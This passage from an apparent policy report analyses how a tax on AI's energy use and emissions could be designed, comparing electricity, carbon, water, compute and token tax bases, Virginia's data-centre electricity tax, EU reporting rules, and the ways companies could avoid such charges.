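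Data were also missing because over half of the reporting sites were *colocation* data centres, whose operators rent space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers. The operator can meter each tenant's electricity but cannot see what the servers do. The Uptime Institute (2025), which advises the industry, called the duty to collect tenants' computing and traffic data "unworkable". It also said that operators were using different measures of computing capacity for ordinary and GPU servers, and asked the Commission to make them state which one they used. A tax on computing capacity would have no standard unit until regulators agree on one.

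These failures concern information that an electricity tax would not need. The incentive to report was also weak. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* found no known consequence for not reporting. A tax office, by contrast, can estimate a bill and send it to anyone who doesn't file.

The public cannot check the figures for individual sites. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed identical wording that made all site-level data confidential, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. An EU official said the Commission had, as usual, analysed the comments and adopted a text reflecting them. Ten legal scholars thought the clause could break transparency rules, and 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking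 it to drop the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

Secrecy would not prevent a tax, since tax returns are normally confidential too, and national governments can already see the data for sites on their territory. But it keeps the data from researchers and local residents, who might notice errors that officials miss. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), whose members include companies that are supposed to supply the data, calls performance standards premature, partly because several rounds of solid data do not yet exist.

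In September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme based on the reports. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the Parliament and the member states would have two months to scrutinise it, and that the first labels should appear in 2027. The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, and its consultation on them closes on 14 December (ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026)).

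Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, explains that each site would receive a grade from A to G for PUE and another for WUE. An A for PUE requires a value of 1.15 or less. The draft moves the measurement of computing energy from the power distribution equipment to the racks. This should make PUE worse, because less energy counts as computing energy, although Linklaters expects it to improve. For example, if a site uses 1,170 kWh, of which 1,030 reaches the distribution equipment and 1,000 reaches the racks, its PUE is 1.14 measured at the distribution equipment and 1.17 measured at the racks. The site would lose its A without using any more electricity, while a tax on the 1,170 kWh would stay the same.

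Buyers will also learn little about AI from the labels. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the March draft for ignoring the efficiency of the computers themselves. A site full of old, half-idle servers could earn an A if its cooling is good. Labels currently depend on figures that the operator supplies, though Linklaters says a review due by the end of 2028 may consider auditing them.

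### The AI Act and American rules

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers who release a new general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of most open models are exempt. Others must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office when it asks, but need not publish it. From August 2026, the Act's timetable lets the Commission fine developers who do not comply.

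On the form in the voluntary code of practice, these developers report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. For inference they report only a benchmarked amount of computation, because energy also depends on the hardware and on how a company runs the model. This limit is sensible, but it means Europe's main AI law will not produce a figure for the energy of a request. The law also places the reporting duty on the developer, while another company may run the model and hold the meter readings.

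The United States has no comparable scheme. In 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and the agency abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected. In 2026 it began pilot studies of data centres in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia. Pilots can show which questions operators can answer, but they don't give a tax office a list of sites and their consumption.

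A bipartisan Senate bill, described in Harder's *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (2026), would require new data centres of at least 20 megawatts to pay the costs they add to the power system. It would not create a public record of energy use, but it would require utilities and regulators to identify these customers and calculate the cost of serving them, and both would help a later tax. One technology industry official warned that the bill could push some developers to build off the grid, where the utility has no meter.

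In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made data centres report their water use. The state's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in California to report their emissions, starting in 2026. These reports follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and cover whole companies, so they cannot be used to work out the emissions of a particular data centre or AI service. American officials would get better data from utility bills than from either measure.

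### Standards for AI energy and carbon

Several organisations are writing standards that could supply the missing definitions. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, developed the Software Carbon Intensity specification, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published as ISO/IEC 21031 in 2024. Its formula is:

score = (energy × emission factor + embodied emissions) ÷ number of units

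The specification settles two of the disputes over carbon accounting. It uses the local grid's emissions, with no credit for certificates or offsets, and it includes a share of the emissions from making the hardware. Google's median prompt would therefore score 0.093 grams, its location-based total. The original specification lets whoever calculates the score choose the unit, so one company can report emissions per user and another per request.

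The foundation's version for AI narrows that choice by separating the score for developing a model from the score for using it, and by counting language models' output in tokens. Both versions let companies model their energy use instead of metering it, and neither gives a single rule for dividing a batch among its requests. A score per token can also make models that write long answers look more efficient than they are. On the ML.ENERGY figures, a problem-solving reply would score only 2.5 times as high per token as a chat reply, although it used 25 times as much energy.

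Standards for buildings are more mature than those for AI. The European standard EN 50600-4-2 defines PUE and the points at which operators can measure it, and the reporting law refers to it. For AI, the ISO technical report ISO/IEC TR 20226 describes the environmental aspects of AI systems but does not prescribe a way to measure them. The engineering association IEEE has opened a project, P7100, to standardise such measurements. The AI Act directs the Commission to request European standards on reducing and documenting AI's use of energy and other resources, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for developing them.

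A company can comply with a voluntary standard and still choose the method that gives the lowest figure. A tax law could adopt the Software Carbon Intensity formula, but lawmakers would still have to say when an estimate may replace a meter reading and, for any charge per request, how to attribute emissions to each request.

### Why a fixed rate per token goes out of date

A law could avoid measuring each request by basing a charge per token on the typical energy used, but that amount changes quickly. Google's 33-fold yearly fall in energy per prompt came partly from smaller models, so the energy per token of any one model probably fell much more slowly. The table shows how soon a fixed rate becomes wrong if energy per token falls steadily at different speeds.

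| Fall in energy per token over a year | Rate compared with the correct one after six months | After a year | Days until the rate is 7.5% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.4 times | 2 times | 38 |
| Threefold | 1.7 times | 3 times | 24 |
| 33-fold | 5.7 times | 33 times | 8 |

Even if energy per token only halved each year, officials would have to revise a charge per token about every five weeks to stay within the trading system's loosest accuracy tier for fuel. Under a charge per kWh, a provider that needs half the electricity for a token automatically pays half as much for it. Officials would need to revise that rate only as the grid's emissions per kWh changed. Google's location-based emission factor fell by 6% in a year, so a rate based on the old factor would have been about 6% too high.

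Legislation takes much longer than five weeks. The first European reports covered 2023, and the consultants published their analysis in July 2025. The Commission used those data to set the thresholds in its 2026 draft (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791*, 2026), and the first labels are due in August 2027. A four-year delay is tolerable for PUE, which changes slowly. If energy per token fell by a factor of three each year, a token rate that took four years to prepare would be about 80 times too high when it took effect.

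Lawmakers could tie the rate to a published average that officials update every month, but someone would have to collect the energy readings and token counts to calculate it. An up-to-date average would still be wrong for most models. Sustainable AI Group's estimates for the same task differ more than 30-fold between models available at the same time, so a single rate would overtax the most efficient models and undertax the least efficient.

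## What the tax could be charged on

Lawmakers could tax AI on many things besides tokens. Ramzanali sorts 34 taxes into six groups: ten on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers that automate, and five general reforms such as a wealth tax. Only three of the 34, those on data centres' electricity, emissions and water, are charged on a measure of environmental harm or something close to one. Many of the others suit two aims that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) lists in addition to correcting specific harms: spreading the gains from AI more fairly and giving the public a stake in AI companies.

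Faivre and Cen compare three designs for a tax to address the harms of data centres. The first taxes each token, or each call to a model through its API, the interface that business customers' software uses. The second taxes purchases of computing, such as rented server time. The third is an excise tax on the electricity and water that data centres use. They do not recommend one over the others and think governments could combine them.

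Any of these taxes needs a *taxpayer*, which owes the money, and a *remitter*, which sends it to the government. A shop, for example, remits the sales tax that its customers owe. A company that owes a tax can often recover the cost by raising its prices. Faivre and Cen point out that this helps a corrective tax work, because higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity.

| Tax base | Who owes it | Who could collect it | What it covers | Link to emissions | Law or proposal |
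|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Data-centre operator | Electricity supplier | Everything on the site, including training and in-house use | Close, within one region | Virginia's tax |
| Emissions | Operator or power station | Tax office | The same | Direct, if the emission factor is right | Uniform carbon tax on AI |
| Water | Operator | Water utility | The same | None | Data-centre water fee |
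| Operators' receipts | Operator | Tax office | Most large sites, with a special rule for in-house use | Very weak | Wyden's proposal |
| Compute hours or spending | Customer renting the chips | Cloud provider | Training and inference on rented chips | Loose | Faivre and Cen's tax on compute purchases |
| Calculations | Company running the chips | Cloud provider | Training and inference | Loose | Discussed as an alternative to a token tax |
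| Tokens | AI provider or its customer | AI provider or its cloud company | Inference that customers pay for | Very weak | Token tax |

### Electricity and Virginia's tax

Virginia has taxed data centres' electricity since 1 July 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), a clause in the state budget, charges operators 1.1 cents per kWh until the end of June 2028. It applies to sites with at least one megawatt of power and cooling capacity, except those that mainly provide internet access or other communications services. Electricity used for AI is taxed the same as electricity used for other computing.

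The electricity supplier adds the tax to the operator's bill as a separate line. When several companies share a site, the one that pays the utility account owes the tax. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, advises operators to check their leases and supply contracts, which may determine who bears the cost. Operators that generate their own power must file a monthly return and pay the tax directly, and they report their use to the state's environmental agency each quarter. The tax therefore covers behind-the-meter power, but the state relies on the operator's own figures for it.

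A site drawing 150 megawatts all year would owe about $14 million under Virginia's electricity tax, compared with $87 million at the carbon charge of 6.6 cents per kWh. Legislators based Virginia's rate on a budget compromise, not on an estimate of harm. The state exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax, and Democrats in the legislature disagreed for months over whether to end the exemption. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that the deal kept the exemption, worth nearly $2 billion a year, and added the electricity tax, which is temporary and expected to cost the industry $600 million a year.

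The exemption covers computers, software, chillers and backup generators. To qualify, an operator must generally invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. Wingfield cites the legislature's audit commission, which estimated that each dollar of sales tax given up brought in 48 cents of other state revenue. On that estimate, the exemption's net cost is about $1 billion a year, and the electricity tax would recover a little over half of it. The exemption makes data centres cheaper to build and the tax makes them more expensive to run, so the two don't cancel out, and a company deciding whether to build in Virginia would still gain overall.

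*Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October* (Schmidt, 2026) reports that the tax raised $66.5 million in October and $91.4 million in the first four months of the fiscal year. The state expects $600 million by the end of June, which would take about $64 million a month from November, slightly less than it raised in October. October may not have been typical, however, because the state only began collecting the tax in September.

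The state keeps at most $600 million a year, the tax on about 55 billion kWh. It returns anything above that, after administrative costs, to operators in proportion to the tax each has paid. Once the industry reaches that level, its total bill is fixed, and each operator in effect pays a share of $600 million. If the sites together use 60 billion kWh, they pay $660 million and get $60 million back, so the effective rate falls to 1.0 cent per kWh. An operator that uses 30% of the total then saves only about 0.7 cents for each kWh it cuts, because the cut also reduces the total over which the $600 million is spread. The other operators' net bills rise to make up the difference. The cap therefore weakens the incentive to cut electricity use, and the effect is strongest for the largest operators.

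Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, worries that the state could gain a stake in more data centres being built, since the revenue helps lower premiums for 200,000 Virginians. The cap limits this problem, because the state collects no more from this tax once sites use more than 55 billion kWh. The legislature could still raise the cap, and it has asked a committee to recommend, by 15 December, other ways to raise money from the industry.

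Senator Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy would apply nationwide. If American data centres used 251 billion kWh in 2025, as Muller estimates, each cent of tax per kWh would raise about $2.5 billion a year. The consumer group Public Citizen also wants a federal electricity tax. Its *Response to Senator Ron Wyden's Data Center Tax Proposal* (2026) suggests defining a data centre as a site of at least 20 megawatts, 20 times Virginia's threshold, and adjusting the tax for operators that cut household electricity rates by at least 1%. Such a discount might win local support, but it would weaken the tax's link with emissions, since the site would emit as much as before.

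The Uptime Institute reports that Sweden and Norway have instead ended reduced electricity tax rates for data centres, and that Finland scheduled them to move to its general rate in July 2026. These changes don't single out data centres for a higher tax, so they avoid the objection that a kWh does the same harm whoever uses it.

A government that wants to tax only AI's electricity has to define AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity a search engine uses counts if the results later help to train a model. One option they suggest is to go by how companies market themselves, so that a firm selling an "AI product" would pay tax on all its data-centre activity. This would be easy to administer and might discourage exaggerated advertising. But two companies with identical servers could owe different amounts because of their marketing, which is unrelated to emissions.

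### Charges for using the grid

A tax on electricity differs from a utility's *tariff*, the prices and conditions that a regulator approves for the utility's customers. Utilities build lines and power stations for the demand they expect. If a data centre uses much less than it asked for, the regulator may let the utility recover part of the cost from households and other businesses. To prevent this, Ohio requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve.

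In addition to its tax, Virginia will have a tariff like Ohio's. From January 2027, large customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity in their contracts and 60% of the generation capacity, according to the American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. States Newsroom's *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026) reports that the regulator has also told Dominion Energy to work out how to charge data centres directly for transmission lines. In E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*, a trade group for data-centre developers says the industry is committed to paying the full cost of its energy.

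A Virginian site that contracts for 100 megawatts but uses only 50 would pay for 85 megawatts of lines and 60 of generation capacity. If it cut its use to 40 megawatts, those two charges would stay the same, but its electricity tax would fall by about $960,000 a year. Companies therefore have a reason to forecast their needs accurately under the tariff and to use less electricity under the tax. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on reserved capacity would work much like the tariff, encouraging steadier and more predictable demand.

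Tariff revenue also goes to the utility to pay for equipment, while tax revenue goes to the government. A grid tariff can't replace an emissions charge, because a data centre that pays the full cost of its power line has still paid nothing for its carbon. If a corrective tax included grid costs, a site that already covered them through a tariff would pay twice. The bipartisan Senate bill would make new data centres of at least 20 megawatts cover the costs they add to the power system, so it belongs with the tariffs.

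### Wyden's tax on receipts

Wyden's proposal is also called an excise, but it would tax operators' *gross receipts*, their total sales before subtracting costs. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff suggested a "low single-digit" rate and promised draft legislation, which Wyden released in October. The proposal would also end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the immediate write-off of equipment costs. Becker (2026), in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, calls the proposal less aggressive than the moratorium on new construction that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed.

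The August plan would exempt internet infrastructure, companies' small in-house IT departments, and small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies. For all but the largest companies, it would also exempt the share of a site's assets that were in service before 2024. If a data centre has $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20%. This second exemption would favour older servers, which generally need more electricity for the same work.

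A tax on sales would miss the computing a company does for its own AI service in its own data centre, because the company sells nothing to itself. The staff would therefore set a *deemed minimum*, an amount of receipts calculated from the site's costs plus a profit margin. The company would pay tax on its actual receipts or on the deemed minimum, whichever was higher. The rule might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to any site that sells more than half its services to one customer whose data-centre spending is at least $2 billion a year.

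Electricity is one of the costs in the deemed minimum, so using less could reduce the tax slightly. Suppose a site has $1 billion of countable costs, including $100 million for electricity, and the law adds a 10% margin and taxes the result at 2%. The tax is $22 million. If the operator halves its electricity use, the tax falls by $1.1 million. At an electricity price of 8 cents per kWh, that is equivalent to an electricity tax of about 0.2 cents per kWh. If the site's actual receipts are higher than the minimum, the operator saves no tax.

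### Emissions and water

Jiang considers carbon one of AI's most easily measured harms and proposes a uniform carbon-based tax on AI, drawing on existing carbon-pricing systems. With a uniform rate per tonne, the charge per kWh varies with the power supply. At $190 a tonne, a site using 100 million kWh a year would owe $15.2 million on a grid emitting 800 grams per kWh and $950,000 on one emitting 50 grams. At Virginia's rate, it would owe $1.1 million on either grid.

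A tax on AI's emissions would be little harder to collect than an electricity tax. The tax office would multiply the metered kWh by an official emissions factor for the region and add the carbon from any fuel burned on site. Jiang is right that the kWh and the fuel are easy to measure, but the factor depends on whether the law uses average, market-based or marginal emissions. A government could instead collect the tax from power stations. It would then not need to separate AI from other uses of electricity, but the tax would become a general carbon tax.

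Water needs a separate tax base because a site can use a lot of it and emit little carbon. Faivre and Cen's third design would charge for each gallon a data centre withdraws. The operator would owe the tax, and the water utility could collect it using the meter it already reads. The charge would not cover the water that power stations use, and a flat rate would not reflect local scarcity. Faivre and Cen therefore mention rates that vary with local conditions. They also hope data centres will switch from drinking water to recycled water, which would happen only if the law taxed recycled water less.

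### Compute hours and spending

Albrecht notes that "compute tax" can refer to a levy on GPU hours, on processing power or on data-centre electricity. Faivre and Cen's version is a tax on buying data-centre computing, which the operator would collect from the customer and pass to the government, as a shop does with sales tax. It would cover training as well as inference, but a company that built its own data centre would pay nothing. To tax internal use as well, governments would have to charge per hour, because a company's use of its own chips has no sale price on which to charge a percentage.

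For rented chips, Faivre and Cen suggest that a percentage of the price may be more natural than a rate per hour, since an hour on a better chip is worth more. Neither tax would match the climate damage well. At $190 a tonne and Google's average emissions, an hour on an H100 causes about 7 cents of damage and an hour on the newest chips about 13 cents. A flat tax of 7 cents an hour would cover only about half the damage from the newest chips. A 4.4% tax would match the damage from an H100 at its median rent of $1.60 an hour, but it would charge 24 cents an hour on the newest chips at $5.45, nearly twice the damage they cause.

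A percentage tax also rises and falls with the rental price. When the rent of a B200 chip more than doubled in spring 2026, a 4.4% tax would have risen from 10 cents an hour to 22, although the chip used no more electricity. A fixed tax per hour would have stayed the same. It rewards a company for getting more work out of each hour, but not for choosing chips that draw less power, improving cooling or using cleaner electricity.

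### Calculations and tokens

Governments could also tax the number of calculations, counted in *FLOPs* (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication). The EU's AI Act already uses the number of FLOPs in training as a rough sign of how capable a model is. The company running the chips would presumably owe the tax, and its cloud provider could report the count. FLOPs are only a loose measure of environmental harm, because newer chips use less energy per calculation and much of the energy used to write a reply goes into reading memory.

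Irwin and colleagues prefer a *token tax*, a usage-based surcharge on model tokens at the point of sale. In their example, a provider that bills a customer $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. They would tax tokens in the customer's country, so that countries without AI companies also receive revenue. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot sold by one business to another would be exempt. It would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a set threshold. The tax would not cover training, or models that companies run on their own machines instead of buying tokens.

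These exemptions suit a tax meant to replace lost revenue without discouraging investment, but they would be a mistake in a corrective tax, since a business's tokens cause the same emissions as a consumer's. They would also make it hard to charge the tax as a percentage of the token bill. Businesses, which would be exempt, commonly pay by the token, while many consumers pay a monthly subscription or use a free service and so have no token bill. A law would have to tax subscriptions instead, or assign a price to each subscriber's tokens.

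Tokens are also an awkward unit to tax. Providers can count them precisely, although economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone would identify a single token. However, each provider splits text in its own way, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for families of models and for languages. The size of the unit is also easy to get wrong. Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a token fee that The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, describes as a fraction of a cent per token. A tenth of a cent per token would be $1,000 per million tokens, 2,000 times the maximum Mark Cuban suggested, so "per token" is probably a mistake.

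Irwin and colleagues accept that a FLOP tax might be easier to audit, but they argue that tokens allow different rates for different kinds of model, while FLOPs reveal less about how a company is using a model. They also argue that a token tax is more stable. If a provider improves its model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half the FLOPs, the code replaces as much human work as before, but the FLOP tax halves while the token tax stays the same.

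This second argument holds for a fixed amount per token, but not necessarily for the percentage that Irwin and colleagues propose. If competition forces the provider to halve its price as its costs fall, a 10% surcharge halves too. The argument also reverses when the aim is environmental, because the tax should then fall when a company needs less computing, as long as energy use falls as well. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes, and a government with both aims could tax tokens to raise revenue and use another base to address the environmental harm.

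### The same reply from two services

Suppose two AI services write the same 500-token reply, and both charge $5 per million tokens. The efficient service uses 0.3 Wh per reply and the wasteful one uses 3 Wh, perhaps because its servers are only half used. For a million replies, the efficient service uses 300 kWh and the wasteful one uses 3,000 kWh, but each bills its customers $2,500.

| Tax on a million replies | Efficient service owes | Wasteful service owes | Efficient service saves by halving its energy | Wasteful service saves by halving its energy |
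|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, at Virginia's 1.1 cents per kWh | $3.30 | $33 | $1.65 | $16.50 |
| Electricity, at 6.6 cents per kWh | $19.80 | $198 | $9.90 | $99 |
| Tokens, at 21.8 cents per million | $109 | $109 | $0 | $0 |
| Tokens, at 10% of the price | $250 | $250 | $0 | $0 |

A tax of 21.8 cents per million tokens would raise the same total from the two services as a tax of 6.6 cents per kWh, but it would charge the efficient service 5.5 times the damage it causes and the wasteful one only 55% of its damage. If both services passed the tax on in full, the electricity tax would add 0.8% to the price of the efficient service and 7.9% to that of the wasteful one. The token tax would add 4.4% to both, so it would give customers no reason to switch to the efficient service.

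Both services already have a reason to save electricity, because they pay for it. At 8 cents per kWh, halving its energy use would cut the wasteful service's electricity bill by $120. The 6.6-cent tax would raise that saving to $219, while a tax on tokens would leave it at $120.

A token tax does reward shorter replies. If both services cut their replies to 250 tokens, each would owe half as much, although the wasteful service would save far more energy. The tax can also penalise an improvement. If the wasteful service switched to a smaller model that used 1,500 tokens, including intermediate working, but only 1 Wh, its electricity tax at 6.6 cents would fall from $198 to $66. Its token tax would rise from $109 to $327 if the intermediate working were counted.

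An emissions tax can change which of the two services owes more. Suppose the efficient one runs at midnight in the invented coal region from the discussion of marginal emissions, and the wasteful one runs at noon in the hydro region. At $190 a tonne and the average factors of 800 and 50 grams per kWh, the efficient service owes $46 for a million replies and the wasteful one owes $29. At the marginal factors of 1,000 and 500 grams, they owe $57 and $285. Here a plain electricity tax would correctly charge the wasteful service more, but an emissions tax based on average factors would charge it less.

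## How a charge on AI use could be avoided

A company can reduce what it owes under an AI tax by changing how or where it works, which is usually legal, or by misreporting what it does, which is illegal. Which methods work depends on what is taxed. Moving servers abroad avoids a state's electricity tax but not a tax on what customers in that state buy. Running a free model on one's own machines avoids a token tax but not a tax on all electricity.

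### Moving the computing

A provider with data centres in several places can move AI work out of a taxed state by changing its software to route requests elsewhere. Faivre and Cen expect electricity and water taxes to make companies "shop" for the cheapest jurisdiction, including abroad. This movement of a taxed activity beyond the tax's reach, called *leakage*, weakens every tax collected where the computers are.

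If the company's other sites have spare capacity, moving the work costs it almost nothing. If they are full, it can swap AI work for other computing. For example, if a state taxes only the electricity used for AI, the company can send its AI work to a site in the next state and bring back the same amount of email and video processing. It then pays no tax, although both sites use as much electricity as before. A swap would not avoid Virginia's tax, which covers all computing.

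Building a new site abroad to avoid the charge would save money only if it didn't delay the opening by much. At the carbon charge of 6.6 cents per kWh, a company would owe 13 cents an hour for one of the newest chips, or about $5,700 over five years of constant use. The same chip rents for $5.45 an hour, or $131 a day, so a delay of more than about six weeks would lose the company more in rental income than it saved in tax. At Virginia's rate of 1.1 cents, the break-even delay is about a week. Grid connections and permits can take years, so a company will usually build where it can get them soonest, even if the tax there is higher.

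ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes taxing AI compute, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that such a tax would push investment abroad, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as competitors. It does not estimate how much investment would move. It also says that companies are already looking abroad because American officials resist new data centres, which suggests that permission to build matters at least as much as tax.

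Distance would do little to stop operators from moving AI computation to avoid a charge. Light takes at least 56 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back through optical fibre, which someone waiting several seconds for a chat reply would not notice. A coding agent that calls the model 100 times would lose about six seconds per session. Legal limits are a greater obstacle. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection, many hospitals and governments require domestic processing, and American export rules limit where companies can send the most advanced chips. None of these rules would stop an operator from moving between American states, such as from Virginia to Ohio.

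### Evidence from comparable taxes

Studies of carbon pricing have found leakage in some industries and not in others. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, compared trade flows with the costs that Europe's carbon market imposed on manufacturers and found no evidence of leakage, though allowances were cheap in those years and many factories received them free. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy*, found leakage in electricity. After several northeastern American states capped power-station emissions in 2009, coal plants there generated less and gas plants in neighbouring states generated more. AI work is more like electricity than manufactured goods, because it travels through cables at almost no cost. A charge by one state would therefore probably cause much more leakage than a national one.

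State tax breaks also suggest that taxes affect where companies build data centres. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data-centre investment receiving the state's sales tax exemption would not have come without it. *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik, 2018) puts the usual figure for business incentives at between 2% and 25%. Data centres may be unusually sensitive to tax breaks because they employ few people and replace expensive equipment every few years, so the exemption keeps saving them money. The 90% figure is uncertain because nobody can observe where the companies would have built without the exemption.

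If a server with eight of the newest chips costs $400,000, a 6% sales tax exemption saves its buyer $24,000, or $4,800 a year over five years. With cooling, the server uses about 139,000 kWh a year. The tax on that electricity would be about $1,500 a year at Virginia's rate and $9,200 at the carbon charge of 6.6 cents per kWh. Virginia's tax therefore recovers only about a third of the exemption. A state that imposed the full carbon charge would recover nearly twice what it had given up, and could lose new sites to neighbouring states.

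The closest comparison to a charge on AI use is Kazakhstan's charge per kWh on digital mining. PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan* gives the original rate, from January 2022, as 1 tenge per kWh, or about 0.23 US cents. The government soon proposed raising this to 10 tenge and, according to The Tribune's *Kazakhstan plans big rise in taxes, electricity tariffs for bitcoin miners*, also wanted to eliminate unregistered "grey mining". From 2023, miners with cheaper electricity paid a higher rate. ForkLog's *Kazakhstan's president signs law setting mining tax rates* lists 10 tenge for miners paying 5 to 10 tenge per kWh, falling in steps to 1 tenge for those paying 25 or more. The top rate was 25 tenge, according to The Astana Times.

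This scale removed much of the advantage of cheap power, but it also gave miners a reason to overstate what they paid. If a miner bought electricity at 8 tenge from a power company with the same owner, the two could agree to raise the price to 25 tenge. The tax would then fall from 10 tenge to 1, and the extra 17 tenge would stay within the group.

Mondaq's *Taxation of Mining and Cryptocurrency Circulation in Kazakhstan Part II* gives the general 2026 rate as 2 tenge, with 1 tenge for renewable power or the miner's own generation, and describes a new 25-tenge rate as effectively a penalty. At the 2022 exchange rate, 2 tenge is about 0.4 cents, roughly a tenth of the 4.5 cents that Hebous and Vernon calculated as the average corrective rate for mining. The fee is therefore a test of whether a government can collect such a charge, but it provides little evidence of how miners would respond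 to a corrective one.

The results are mixed. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners* reports that licensed miners paid 35 billion tenge in taxes from 2023 to May 2026, mostly as value-added tax (VAT) on imported equipment. Their output fell from about 3,400 bitcoins in 2024 to 2,300 in 2025 and 519.5 in the first five months of 2026. Part of the fall is because Bitcoin's rules halved the reward for mining in April 2024. The halving cannot explain the further drop in 2026, but expansion by miners in other countries could, since all miners compete for the same coins. Meanwhile, the number of registered companies rose to 78, the highest since late 2023.

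In August 2026 the government tried a different approach, offering large miners electricity at capped prices for ten years in exchange for part of the coins they mine, according to Orda.kz's *Electricity in Exchange for Crypto*. A government could make a similar offer to AI companies, such as a faster grid connection for sites that install meters the government can read. That would work on a company that needs 150 megawatts, but not on one with a few servers in an office.

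### Charging where the user is

The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would apply in the customer's country, so moving the servers would not avoid it. European VAT on digital services already works this way, and sellers identify the customer's country from evidence such as billing and internet addresses. Consumers could disguise their location, and a multinational could buy tokens through a subsidiary in an untaxed country for staff elsewhere, so the law would need to tax tokens according to where the staff work.

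This solves the problem of location but makes it harder to match the tax to the harm. A tax office cannot meter data centres in other countries, so it would have to charge a default amount, as the EU's carbon border charge does for steel, and reduce it for providers with verified figures. If every country taxed only its own users, a data centre in Virginia would also owe the United States nothing for the emissions from serving Brazilians. A country could instead tax its own data centres' electricity, apply a matching charge to AI services from abroad and subtract any charge already paid there.

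The trade risk is serious because most leading AI companies are American. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs on countries that taxed digital services, and suggest that a group of countries act together. They point out that the EU enforced its data-protection law and passed its AI Act despite American opposition. However, those are regulations, and the tariff threats were over taxes. Hebous and Vernon-Lin also call for countries to coordinate, since stricter measures in one country can cause data centres to move to countries with lower standards.

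On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax one way of avoiding a domestic charge, building data centres abroad. He said at a news conference that American companies that did so would face "a tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials and gave no rate, date or list of companies. He singled out a planned site in Finland and said he wanted to stay ahead of China. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that the announcement came weeks after data centres became a contentious issue in the midterm elections.

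Such a tax could make an American carbon charge harder to avoid, but it would still not cover foreign companies, and perhaps not American ones that rent computing from a foreign owner. Without an American carbon charge, the tax could increase emissions. Finland, for example, gets most of its electricity from nuclear, wind and hydroelectric plants, so a data centre that moved from there to an average American grid would probably cause more emissions.

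### Owning the machines and the power

A company can also avoid a token tax by downloading an open model and running it itself. It then buys no tokens, and if it uses its own servers, no cloud computing either. A few servers in an office fall below the size at which data-centre taxes apply. But the company gives up the best closed models and has to maintain its own system. A 10% token tax would therefore persuade a company to switch only if running its own model costs less than 10% more than the provider's price.

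A tax on AI use can be worse for the environment than no tax if people avoid it by running models on their own computers. Adolf used Apple's measurements of its M5 Ultra desktop computer to estimate that a model with 27 billion parameters takes at most 15 joules per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer would use about 2 Wh, around six times OpenAI's figure for an average ChatGPT query. Compressing the model might cut this three- or fourfold, but a desktop used by one person still cannot spread the energy of each pass through the model across many users. Irwin and colleagues suggest that governments register advanced GPUs and monitor their use through the hardware, though a register of data-centre chips would miss desktops like Apple's. A carbon charge at the power station would cover the electricity used by both desktops and data centres.

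Larger companies can avoid a tax on purchases of computing by building a data centre instead of renting one. This takes years and a great deal of money, but there are cheaper ways to reduce the tax. A company can buy the chips and rent only the data centre space, so that it pays tax only on space, power and cooling. Or it can set up a subsidiary that owns the chips and rents them to the parent for less than the market rent. If the subsidiary charged $1 an hour for a chip with a market rent of $5.45, a 4.4% tax would fall from 24 cents an hour to 4.4 cents.

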